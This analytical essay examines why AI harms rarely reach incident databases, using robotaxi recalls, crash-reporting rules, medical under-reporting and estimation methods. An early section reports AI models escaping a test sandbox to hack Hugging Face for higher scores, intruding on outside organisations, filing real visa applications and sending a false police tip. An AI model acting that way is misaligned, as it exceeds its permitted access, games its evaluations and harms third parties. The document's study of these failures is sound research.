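When gradual harm enters the databases, it is usually because it ended in a sudden event. Jiao and colleagues discuss a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot. They observe that an exchange can end in harm even if no single message crosses a safety threshold. If the conversations had left the teenager isolated but alive, the databases would probably have no entry.

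### How the AI agent incidents of 2026 came to light

Victims and developers disclosed the best-known AI failures of 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that it had suffered an unusually automated cyberattack. It had already gone to the police without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*).

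OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills in a supposedly isolated environment. The models got out, reached the internet and inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test. They broke in and took information that helped them score higher. No law required OpenAI to disclose this, although the police report had made it more likely that someone would trace the attack. An OpenAI staff member told Booth that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company.

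OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*). The search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside evaluation group. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

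The fourth case went unnoticed for about seven months, even though the company had a full written record of it. People discovered it only because they went back and read the transcripts.

More disclosures followed in October. Hoefer writes that Anthropic had asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there, one in May and 19 in August. Officials processed none of them.

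A company can disclose a failure and still leave out the details outsiders would need to find or count it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several such failures but did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request. The public learned the details of the visa applications because a State Department official spoke to Curi, Caputo and Fried, who reported the numbers in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026).

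Another of Anthropic's models had sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, and the police complained about the delay.

### Whether these were generalization failures

The Hugging Face breach counts as an incident here because a company suffered a real intrusion. Whether it was also a generalization failure depends on what OpenAI had rewarded in training. The models seem to have been optimizing for a higher score. If cheating had raised their scores in training, they were doing what they had learned to do, and the breach was specification gaming, like the vacuum cleaner that drove backwards. If they could score well in training only by solving the problems, they may have learned to pursue the score instead of solutions, which would be goal misgeneralization. The difference would have shown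 only when they could raise the score another way. OpenAI's training records could help determine which it was.

Anthropic's four intrusions resemble concept shift. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the model online. The situation may have looked familiar to the model while the right response had changed, because breaking into the server is the assignment in a sealed simulation but an attack on a stranger on the open internet. A human security tester given the same false assurance might have made the same mistake, however. How far the model was at fault depends on whether it saw signs that the systems were real and continued anyway.

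The visa applications caused no known harm beyond the trouble of dealing with them, so they are closer to a near miss. They are also a plausible case of goal misgeneralization. As long as practice forms load, the goals "submit the form" and "submit the practice form" lead to the same behaviour, so a model could learn either one. They lead to different behaviour only when the practice form is missing.

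Unclear instructions are the main alternative explanation. According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's report, Anthropic calls most of the October cases "persistence", meaning that the model works around an obstacle when it can't finish a task as given. Anthropic thinks clearer limits on the tasks might have prevented some of these cases. Testers could investigate this by removing the practice form again and explicitly telling the model never to use the live site. The original instructions would be a likely cause if the model stopped, while a learned drive to finish the task would be more plausible if it submitted the form anyway. Even then, testers would have to check how often training had included missing forms before blaming a distribution shift.

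### Who has reason to expose failures

Reporters who want stories and plaintiffs who want compensation are powerful opponents of secrecy. Zillow's shareholders and the people arrested after false face recognition matches put far more on the public record than the companies and police forces had volunteered. Hugging Face announced its breach before OpenAI said anything about it.

Other AI developers also look for faults. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon reported a possible way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model. The US government then imposed export controls on Fable and a related model, Mythos, and Anthropic suspended both for all users, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Amazon builds its own models but also invests in Anthropic, so even a business partner may report a problem.

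Public interest in AI may cause some kinds of failure to be overreported. Twenty visa applications drew a White House statement and national coverage, although nobody processed them. A clerk who sent 20 incomplete forms to the wrong website would not have made the news. Agent failures are new and make good stories, and developers can use their logs to trace them to a particular model.

Secrecy may not be the main reason documented generalization failures are scarce. If companies knew of many serious injuries or losses from distribution shift, some of their former employees would probably have described them by now. Employees do speak out. For example, WDBO reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly in 2026 over concerns that the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly. That complaint was about how companies develop AI, though, and did not include a case of distribution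 shift harming a patient or borrower.

The lack of such leaks is much weaker evidence about harms that nobody inside the companies has noticed, because people can't leak what they don't know. The Philadelphia police had the false tip for more than two months, and Anthropic had the transcript, before anyone connected the two. A hospital may have no such transcript to connect to a harm.

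## Road vehicles, where reporting is compulsory

Driving comes closest to a fair test of the three explanations. A crash leaves damage, witnesses and often a police report, so people notice it far more easily than a low score from a hospital's risk model. US regulators also require companies to report many crashes, and firms that run their own robotaxis know how far the cars have driven. If few harms are documented elsewhere mainly because they go undetected or are kept secret, generalization failures in driving should be well documented.

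### The federal crash-reporting order

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, ordered 108 companies to report certain crashes, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that reports under the older rules arrived only quarterly and did not identify automated vehicles. Manufacturers could also leave out a death unless someone had already alleged a defect.

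The order now names 106 companies and covers two kinds of system. An automated driving system, such as Waymo's, does all the driving under certain conditions. A Level 2 driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires a company to report a qualifying crash if the system was in use during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it.

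| | Automated driving systems | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Report within five days | Death, hospital treatment, a struck pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag deployment or a tow-away | The same, except tow-aways |
| Report by the 15th of the next month | Most other crashes that damage property | Nothing further |
| Crash reports NHTSA expects each year | 5,425 | 3,704 |

The expected totals are NHTSA's estimates from May 2026, and NHTSA considers the Level 2 figure somewhat high. The five days begin when a company hears of a crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not checked the claim. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

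NHTSA has gradually loosened these rules. Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) describes an amendment that introduced a five-day deadline for less serious ones. In 2025 NHTSA gave companies five days to report the most serious crashes too, reasoning that the shorter deadline made them keep staff on call at weekends, while its own follow-up often took several days to begin. It also stopped requiring reports of minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated one and did no more than $1,000 of damage. In 2026 it kept the order unchanged after considering 14 public comments.

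### What the reports leave out

The published reports do not appear to classify distribution shift as a cause. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* lists the contents of the data files, including the company, the vehicle, the road surface, the object struck and a written narrative, but it does not list a cause.

The closest question to whether a crash was a generalization failure is whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, the conditions in which the company intends the system to drive. That domain can include conditions that are rare in the training data. For example, a company may intend its cars to drive at night in a city where people cross the road anywhere, but train them on few examples of people doing so. If a car crashed because it failed to generalize to those conditions, the company would still report that it was within its domain.

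A company can ask NHTSA to keep three items in a crash report confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was within its design domain, and all or part of the narrative. Outsiders would need these items to investigate a distribution shift. The version would let them check whether a fault began with an update, and the design domain answer and narrative would help them judge whether the situation was unusual. NHTSA still sees this information, but expects to spend only about 15 minutes reviewing most reports. That may be long enough to spot a crash worth investigating, but not to compare it with the company's training data.

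The order also doesn't require companies to report how many miles their vehicles have driven, so NHTSA does not adjust its crash counts for mileage. Crashes involving driver assistance are still hard to detect because most of these cars belong to private owners. Some manufacturers receive crash data automatically from their cars, while others may hear of a crash only if the owner complains. NHTSA warns that a company with better data may therefore report more crashes than its competitors.

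### The Uber death in Tempe

The best-documented fatal case predates the order. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes, reports in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that the road was dry and had street lighting.

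The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019), so the software had time to act. But it switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, never as a pedestrian, and could not correctly predict her path. Investigators said the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (Streetsblog USA, 2019).

Investigators could establish this because the car had recorded what its sensors detected and how the software interpreted it. Uber also ran the recorded sensor data through a revised version of its software. Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The comparison was useful because the software changed while the road, the lighting and Herzberg's movements stayed the same.

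The simulation has two weaknesses. Uber ran it, and the revised software may have differed from the original in many ways. A better test of distribution shift would keep the original software and move Herzberg to a marked crossing. If the software then recognised her, where she crossed would have caused the error. Even that result would not show whether the training data contained too few jaywalkers or a programmer had written a rule that ignored them. The death is a clear case of a system failing in a situation its developers had not planned for. It is probably also a generalization failure, but that is unproven.

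The NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety management. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash. A database that recorded only the probable cause would attribute the death to human inattention.

Crash counts would have given little warning of this fault. Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 crashes in the previous seven months, but Entrepreneur reports that other vehicles had hit them in 33 of these.

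### Robotaxis in closed freeway lanes

Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes in 2026. Waymo described the first events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a report that manufacturers must file when they recall a product. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

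Waymo restricted freeway driving after each set of events and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. The recall installed new software that was better at recognising construction zones and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June and finished updating the vehicles four days later.

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight events in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In one case, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day a robotaxi tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

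California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that earlier corrective measures had not prevented further events. Waymo then suspended freeway rides nationwide and issued a second recall covering 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November the company was still working on a permanent fix.

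These events are plausible generalization failures. Closed lanes are much rarer than open ones, and cones or signs can change the right response on an otherwise familiar-looking road. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo attributes the autumn events to unusual circumstances. But Waymo's June report says the cars failed to recognise construction zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A car with the second fault might recognise the cones and still drive between them. Waymo does not say how many of the 13 spring events involved each fault.

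Waymo could investigate because it owned every affected car and knew what software each one was running. The autumn events were near misses, so the crash-reporting order would not have brought them to light. They became public through recall reports, the California regulator and a widely shared video. The recall reports describe a possible distribution shift as a product defect, which supports the relabelling explanation.

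The 13 spring events also occurred on only three dates. Every car that runs the same software can make the same mistake at the same closure, so these were not 13 independent failures. Such clustering makes the fault easier to notice than scattered errors by human drivers, but one badly marked closure could endanger several cars on the same night.

### School buses and flooded roads

Waymo traced another fault to a specific software release. Its cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, when some cars stopped for a school bus, the software calculated that they were in its way, and they drove on while its stop arm was out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) states that this behaviour appeared only with the new release, which is good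 evidence that the release caused it.

The older feature had started to receive different predictions, much as the intensive care model received different inputs when the hospital replaced its data management software. This was not distribution shift in the ordinary sense, because the streets had not changed. But when engineers change one part of a system, another part can still face unfamiliar inputs. Waymo left the space for the cause blank on the recall form, although it explained the fault elsewhere on the form.

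Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November 2025. The school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA that robotaxis had illegally passed its buses 19 times that school year, including five times after Waymo's 5 November letter about the fix. Some of the cars in those five cases may not have received the update yet. A delayed update cannot explain passings in 2026, however, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had failed.

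A case from January 2026 shows that a repeated event may have a new cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote worker a question about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. The investigators had both the bus's camera footage and a record of the exchange. With only the footage, they might have blamed the software for the worker's error.

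No crash occurred in that case, and Waymo reported none from the fault it fixed in 2025. Much of the evidence came from cameras on the buses. NHTSA opened its original investigation after a media report about an event in Atlanta, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Compulsory crash reports therefore did not capture this hazard to children, which cameras and a news story revealed.

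Recall reports can also help explain entries in the general databases, such as the one about the robotaxi on a flooded road in San Antonio. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted the next month, describes a defect in which cars on faster roads could detect a flooded lane and slow down but fail to stop. If the San Antonio car had this defect, its sensors probably detected the water, and the error was in how the software responded.

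### Fewer injuries despite the failures

Waymo's cars can have serious faults in unusual conditions and still injure fewer people than human drivers do. In November 2026, Fortune reported Waymo's own finding that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026.

The comparison is between Waymo's injury crashes per driverless mile and an estimated rate for human drivers in the areas Waymo serves. The human rate is harder to estimate, because police records miss many minor crashes while robotaxis record almost everything. Waymo has adjusted the police figures upwards in its published comparisons to allow for this. If the adjustment is too large, robotaxis will look safer than they are.

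The 82% figure leaves considerable room for error. It puts Waymo's rate at 18% of the human estimate. If that estimate were twice the true human rate, Waymo's rate would be 36% of the true rate, still a reduction of 64%. The estimate would have to be more than five times the true rate for the advantage to disappear. Outsiders can compare Waymo's crash count with its reports to NHTSA, but they rely largely on the company for its mileage.

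The evidence on deaths is much weaker. American drivers average slightly more than one death per 100 million miles, or about three in 270 million miles, so a difference of one or two could easily be due to chance.

An average also says little about rare conditions. In this invented example, the robotaxis have 82% fewer injury crashes overall but do worse than people in closures and floods:

| Conditions | Miles driven | Injury crashes with human drivers | Injury crashes with robotaxis |
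|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary roads | 99 million | 396 | 60 |
| Closures, floods and other rare conditions | 1 million | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 100 million | 400 | 72 |

The robotaxis have 328 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would. If they crashed as rarely in the unusual conditions as on ordinary roads, they would have about one crash there instead of 12. The generalization failures therefore cause about 11 crashes even though the robotaxis greatly reduce the total, much like the shift in the sepsis example.

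The choice of baseline also affects how to judge California's freeway ban. If Waymo's passengers switch to human-driven cars, the ban reduces injuries only if those drivers are safer on freeways than Waymo is. The overall 82% figure doesn't show whether they are, because Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its 15 metropolitan areas and most of its miles were probably on other roads.

Human drivers are also an imperfect standard for judging robotaxis. In the January school bus case, five other vehicles passed the stopped bus. A robotaxi's error may add little danger if most human drivers would have made it too, although a company can correct the error across its whole fleet at once.

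This evidence suggests that few robotaxi injuries are documented because few occur. Companies monitor their fleets closely and must report crashes, yet injuries appear to be few relative to the miles driven. The evidence is much less informative about driver assistance, because manufacturers miss some crashes and need not report mileage. It also does not show that failures in unfamiliar conditions are rare, since the closed-lane and school bus events mostly did not lead to crashes.

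### Why vehicle makers appear so often in incident databases

Vehicle makers are prominent in the general AI databases. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined two of these databases as they stood in May 2024. In the AI Incident Database, 39 of 657 incidents involved systems deployed by Tesla, more than for any other company, and 12 involved systems deployed by Cruise. In the AIAAIC Repository, 86 of 905 entries concerned the automotive sector, and only the media, entertainment, sports and arts sector had more.

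These counts mostly reflect how visible the crashes were, since both databases depend on news coverage. Neither database adjusts for miles driven. Tesla has sold millions of cars, while Cruise ran a far smaller fleet, so Tesla's higher count doesn't mean its cars were more dangerous. Cruise's cars may also have received more coverage per crash because they had no driver.

Even so, the databases contain only a small fraction of vehicle crashes. NHTSA expects more than 9,000 crash reports in one year, many times the number of incidents from all industries in either database. Vehicles are prominent in the databases because harms from lending or hospital models are recorded there even less often.

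Incident databases can list a dramatic fault that injured no one. The OECD's monitor lists the June recall under the title *Waymo Recalls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis Over AI Navigation Flaw in U.S* (2026), although the recall report describes no collision. Even NHTSA may never learn of a driver-assistance crash that puts someone in hospital if the manufacturer doesn't hear about it.

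## Estimating the harms that were never recorded

Vehicle makers are legally required to report crashes but still miss some, and most other users of AI have no such duty. Epidemiologists and ecologists often estimate what their records leave out. Three of their methods can roughly bound the number of harms missing from the AI record, although each relies on assumptions that are hard to check for machine learning.

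### What an empty record can rule out

Suppose a hospital's model has scored 10,000 patients and the hospital has recorded no harm. If the model harms each patient with probability r, independently of the others, the chance of no harm among n patients is (1 − r)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3. Anyone who sees no events in n trials can therefore be 95% confident that

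r < 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 patients it gives a ceiling of 0.03%, or three patients.

The rule assumes that every harm is recorded. If only a share p of harms is recorded, recorded harms occur at the rate rp, and the ceiling on r rises from 3/n to 3/(np).

| Share of harms that reach the record (p) | Ceiling on the harm rate | Ceiling on harms among 10,000 patients |
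|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0.03% | 3 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1% | 3% | 300 |

A p of 5% is close to the typical reporting rate for drug side effects. To document a harm as a generalization failure, someone must also trace the error to a distribution shift. If that happened for one in five of the reported harms, p would be 1%, about the same as in the cough app example. The true number of harms could still be zero in every row.

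The upper bound depends more on the guess at p than on one extra case. One recorded harm would raise the 3 in the formula only to about 4.7, whereas lowering p from 5% to 1% would multiply the bound by five.

The patients also have to resemble the ones of interest. If the hospital opened a cancer ward after the model had scored 9,900 patients, only the last 100 provide any evidence about the shift. With p at 5%, their ceiling is 3/(100 × 0.05), or 60%. A long record without reported harm can therefore rule out frequent harm in familiar conditions but provide almost no evidence about unfamiliar ones. Clustered errors, like Waymo's in closed lanes, weaken the evidence further, because patients who share a software fault count as fewer independent trials than there are patients.

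### Comparing two lists

Ecologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake without draining it. They catch some, mark them, release them and later catch some more. If a fifth of the second catch carries marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the population. The same method, called capture-recapture, works on two lists of harms:

total ≈ (list A × list B) / overlap

Say a hospital's incident system lists 60 harms, an insurer's claims file lists 40, and 12 appear in both. The estimated total is 60 × 40 / 12 = 200. Together the two lists contain 88 different harms, so an estimated 112 are on neither.

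Researchers use this method where records are poor. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) applies an elaborate version to migrants' deaths and estimates that 62% to 81% of them were recorded, which would make the true toll 1.2 to 1.6 times the recorded one.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of harm to pregnant women in police crash reports, cites a review by Hook and Regal on the two assumptions that fail most often. The first is that the lists are independent, so that being on one makes a case no more likely to be on the other. The second is that every case has the same chance of appearing.

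AI incident databases violate the first assumption, because the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database both depend on the news. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the two probably draw on substantially overlapping sources. If 1,000 harms occur, the press covers 100 of them, and each database independently picks up 60 of those 100, then about 36 appear in both, and the formula gives 60 × 60 / 36 = 100. This correctly estimates how many harms the press covered but misses the other 900.

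The second assumption fails because severe harms attract more attention. Suppose 100 harms are severe and 900 are mild, and each of two unrelated lists includes 80% of the severe ones and 5% of the mild ones. Each list then has 125 harms, about 66 appear on both, and the formula gives a total of about 240 instead of 1,000. A researcher could get the right answer by estimating severe and mild harms separately, but the figure for mild harms would depend on an overlap of two or three cases. The migrant study models severity for the same reason, and finds that deadlier incidents are more likely to be recorded.

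Poor matching raises the estimate instead. If the hospital's researchers failed to match four of the 12 shared cases because the insurer had used different dates or names, the estimate would rise from 200 to 300.

Small counts make these estimates even less reliable. In their study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues found six individual cases for 2025 in the AI Incident Database and three in the OECD's monitor. If all three were also in the AI Incident Database, the formula would give six cases in total. If only one was, it would give 18.

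### Estimating harm from use

The self-harm study relied mainly on a third method, which combines how much people use a system with how often it fails. Mengesha and colleagues set out to estimate the number of conversations in which a person in the United States sought a chatbot's support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

A language model found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024, both about individual suicides, and 12 for 2025. The 2025 entries were six individual cases, three safety tests and three general accounts, such as a warning from the American Psychological Association. The model estimated that these 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, almost all of them from two of the general accounts.

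Mengesha and colleagues therefore built an estimate from public usage figures. They took ChatGPT's weekly users, assumed that 18% were in the United States, and scaled the result to include other chatbots according to their shares of web traffic. This gave about 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If the same rate holds for every chatbot, about 51,000 people in the United States had such conversations each week in January 2024, and about 365,000 in December 2025.

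Finally, Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often the chatbots responded badly. They assumed, based on OpenAI's test results, that 60% of responses were undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Exposure: conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
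| Undesired responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Undesired responses per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |

Total harm by this measure grew while the rate per conversation fell by 44%. The database entries grew twice as fast as exposure, which suggests that the rate rose. The same team's comparison of OECD entries with the number of people who use chatbots for emotional support also suggested that harm was growing faster than use. Lawsuits and press attention could explain the difference if they led to more entries for the same amount of harm. But deaths could also rise while the average response improved, for instance if a few vulnerable people began to have much longer conversations.

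Nobody knows how many injuries followed from the 4 million responses. Some people who received a bad response may have fared no worse than they would have without a chatbot, and the study had no comparison group. Dividing 12 entries by 4 million responses therefore doesn't give the probability that a harm gets documented. The estimate also isn't limited to failures caused by distribution shift, because a chatbot that learned in training to agree with its users could fail in this way even in conversations much like its training data.

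Nearly everything in the calculation also depends on one company's figures. OpenAI published the 0.15% in October 2025 as an initial estimate, and Mengesha and colleagues applied it to two years and to all of OpenAI's competitors. The failure rates come from conversations that OpenAI chose because they were likely to elicit bad responses, and OpenAI warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The real numbers could be far lower than 2.4 million and 4 million.

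If the tests exaggerated failures equally in both years, the rate of undesired responses per conversation would still fall by the same percentage. At a tenth of the assumed failure rates, for example, the number of undesired responses would rise from 240,000 in 2024 to 400,000 in 2025, but the rate would fall by 44%. However, OpenAI's measurements differ on how much its models improved. The assumed shares imply that the October 2025 model gave 87% fewer undesired responses than the 2024 models. Clinicians who compared it with GPT-4o, an earlier model, on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found 52% fewer. With the clinicians' figure, the 2025 rate would be roughly 0.43 to 0.49, a fall of 20% to 30%.

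Even the size of the drop in failures from August to October 2025 depends on the measure. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that failures on a test about self-harm instructions fell from 19.5% to 11%, a 44% reduction. OpenAI estimates that failures in ordinary traffic fell by 65%.

Mengesha and colleagues measured the uncertainty by simulating possible outcomes, allowing for errors of roughly a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates. A rate that fell as use grew received 59% of the weight, a rising rate received 10%, and the remaining 31% fitted no category.

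The method works better when someone has counted the harms directly. Mengesha and colleagues divided the automated-vehicle crashes in federal reports, 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, by an estimated 57 million and 187 million miles. The rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 crashes per million miles. The 2025 mileage estimate depends on Waymo's share of the industry, for which they averaged two figures, 49% and 68%. Using either figure alone would put the 2025 rate between roughly 4.4 and 7.5, still below the 2024 rate. But the regulator stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes in 2025, so part of the fall may come from missing reports.

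A trend in recorded harms can be more reliable than a total, because underreporting cancels out if databases capture the same share of harms each year. If they capture 1% in both years, a doubling of entries means that harms doubled. But if the share rises from 1% to 2%, entries double even when the number of harms stays the same.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The cough app's range spanned a factor of 256, so an analyst with no better information about the four filters should not estimate its total.

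### Under-reporting in medicine

Researchers have measured p for medicine many times by comparing official reports with a fuller count. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers looked intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached the reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not. In the middle half of the studies, between 82% and 98% went unreported, so each report represented about 6 to 50 reactions.

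Even serious drug reactions often went unreported. In general practice, the median share unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, but in hospitals it was 95% for serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin detaches. Only 4% of the 674 episodes over six years reached the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, by contrast, a report was filed for 71.6% of patients with severe skin reactions to drugs.

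The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has made a similar comparison for harm in hospitals. Its reviewers read the medical records of 770 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, and found 299 harms. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that, of the 266 harms hospitals answered questions about, they had captured only 94 in their own systems. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of those 94. They reported five of the 15 and voluntarily reported another seven harms. Hospitals therefore reported 12 of the 266 harms, or 4.5%, to outside bodies, not counting confidential reports to patient safety organisations.

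Two of the harms that hospitals failed to report contributed to deaths. One patient with sepsis had waited five days for surgery to treat dying intestinal tissue. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* adds that hospitals were no more likely to record severe harms than temporary ones. For 46% of the harms they missed, staff had not considered the event to be harm.

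Reporting has improved since the inspector general's first study. Hospitals missed 86% of harms in that study and 49% in the later one, where it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%. The first study also found that hospitals had reported only three of 293 harms to the states, although state rules covered 35 of them.

The share of harms that gets recorded varies just as widely in other fields. *Counting the Uncounted* cites a study in Hyderabad, India, in which police learned of only 2.3% of non-fatal road injuries treated in outpatient clinics. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, a list of the inspector general's work, notes that US nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that caused a major injury and a hospital stay.

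| Harm | Share reported | Actual harms per report |
|---|---:|---:|
| Severe skin reactions, one Australian centre | 71.6% | 1.4 |
| Serious falls in US nursing homes | 57% | 1.8 |
| Drug reactions, median of 37 studies | 6% | 17 |
| Harms to Medicare patients, reported outside the hospital | 4.5% | 22 |
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis, Canada | 4% | 25 |
| Non-fatal outpatient road injuries, Hyderabad | 2.3% | 43 |

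### Do these rates apply to machine learning?

There is a good argument that machine learning records a smaller share of its harms than medicine does. Doctors train to recognise side effects, know which drugs a patient took, and have had official reporting systems for decades. The people a model harms often don't know that it played a part. A drug reaction can also be reported before anyone explains how the drug caused it, whereas classifying a harm as a generalization failure requires evidence of a distribution shift. On this view, an estimate of 17 harms for every recorded one would be cautious.

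But the factor of 17 multiplies confirmed cases, and machine learning has very few of those, so the estimate is zero wherever no case has been confirmed. AI records also contain false positives, such as the two deaths filed under a blood glucose monitor in the US device database. Multiplying those by 17 would wrongly add 34 deaths to the estimate. Medicine's reporting rates come from comparisons in which researchers had already found the unreported harms, so they can't establish that similar harms exist in a field where nobody has looked.

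The rates vary too much for a single multiplier. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* warns that under-reporting may differ between individual drugs and between serious and minor reactions, and the values in the table range from 1.4 to 43. Reporting of machine learning harms probably varies at least as much. A robotaxi crash that puts someone in hospital almost certainly leads to a report, while a small rise in sepsis deaths may never lead to one.

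Medical rates are therefore most useful for testing how much a conclusion depends on p, and they can't support a claim about how many people AI has injured. Someone who argues that an empty record proves a model safe should check whether the argument still holds at p = 5%, since doctors and hospitals often report no more than that.

Repeating the inspector general's exercise with a deployed model would give a better estimate of p. Reviewers would read the records of a random sample of the people the model scored, look for harms, and check how many had reached any database. The inspector general found 299 harms in 770 records because hospital care had harmed a quarter of the patients. If a shift harmed one patient in 1,000, a sample of that size would probably contain at most one case, and reviewers would need about 30,000 records to expect 30. By the rule of three, finding no harms among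 770 patients would only put the upper limit on the harm rate at about 0.4%.

Reviewers of a medical model could reduce their work by starting with patients who deteriorated after a low score, then checking a smaller random sample of everyone else. *Counting the Uncounted* uses a similar check, auditing a sample of the police reports that its software had not flagged. The reviewers would still need a comparison group to tell which harms the model had caused.

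## What the scarcity implies about alignment risk

If deployed AI systems often pursued goals their developers did not intend, some of them would probably have hurt people by now. Sceptics about alignment risk can point out that hardly any such cases are on record. How much this should lower estimates of the risk depends on how many recorded cases we would expect if the risk were serious, which depends in turn on how likely such harms are to be documented.

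### When missing evidence counts

According to the philosopher Elliott Sober, an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable. Failing to observe something therefore counts against a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis made that observation more probable than its rival did. One of Sober's examples is a fishing net with holes ten inches wide. The net would catch only fish longer than ten inches however many smaller fish were in the lake, so the catch is not evidence that the lake has no small fish.

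In terms of odds, the rule is

posterior odds of serious risk = prior odds × P(thin record | serious risk) / P(thin record | low risk)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, while a ratio of 0.5 halves them. Someone who began at 50% would then end at 33%.

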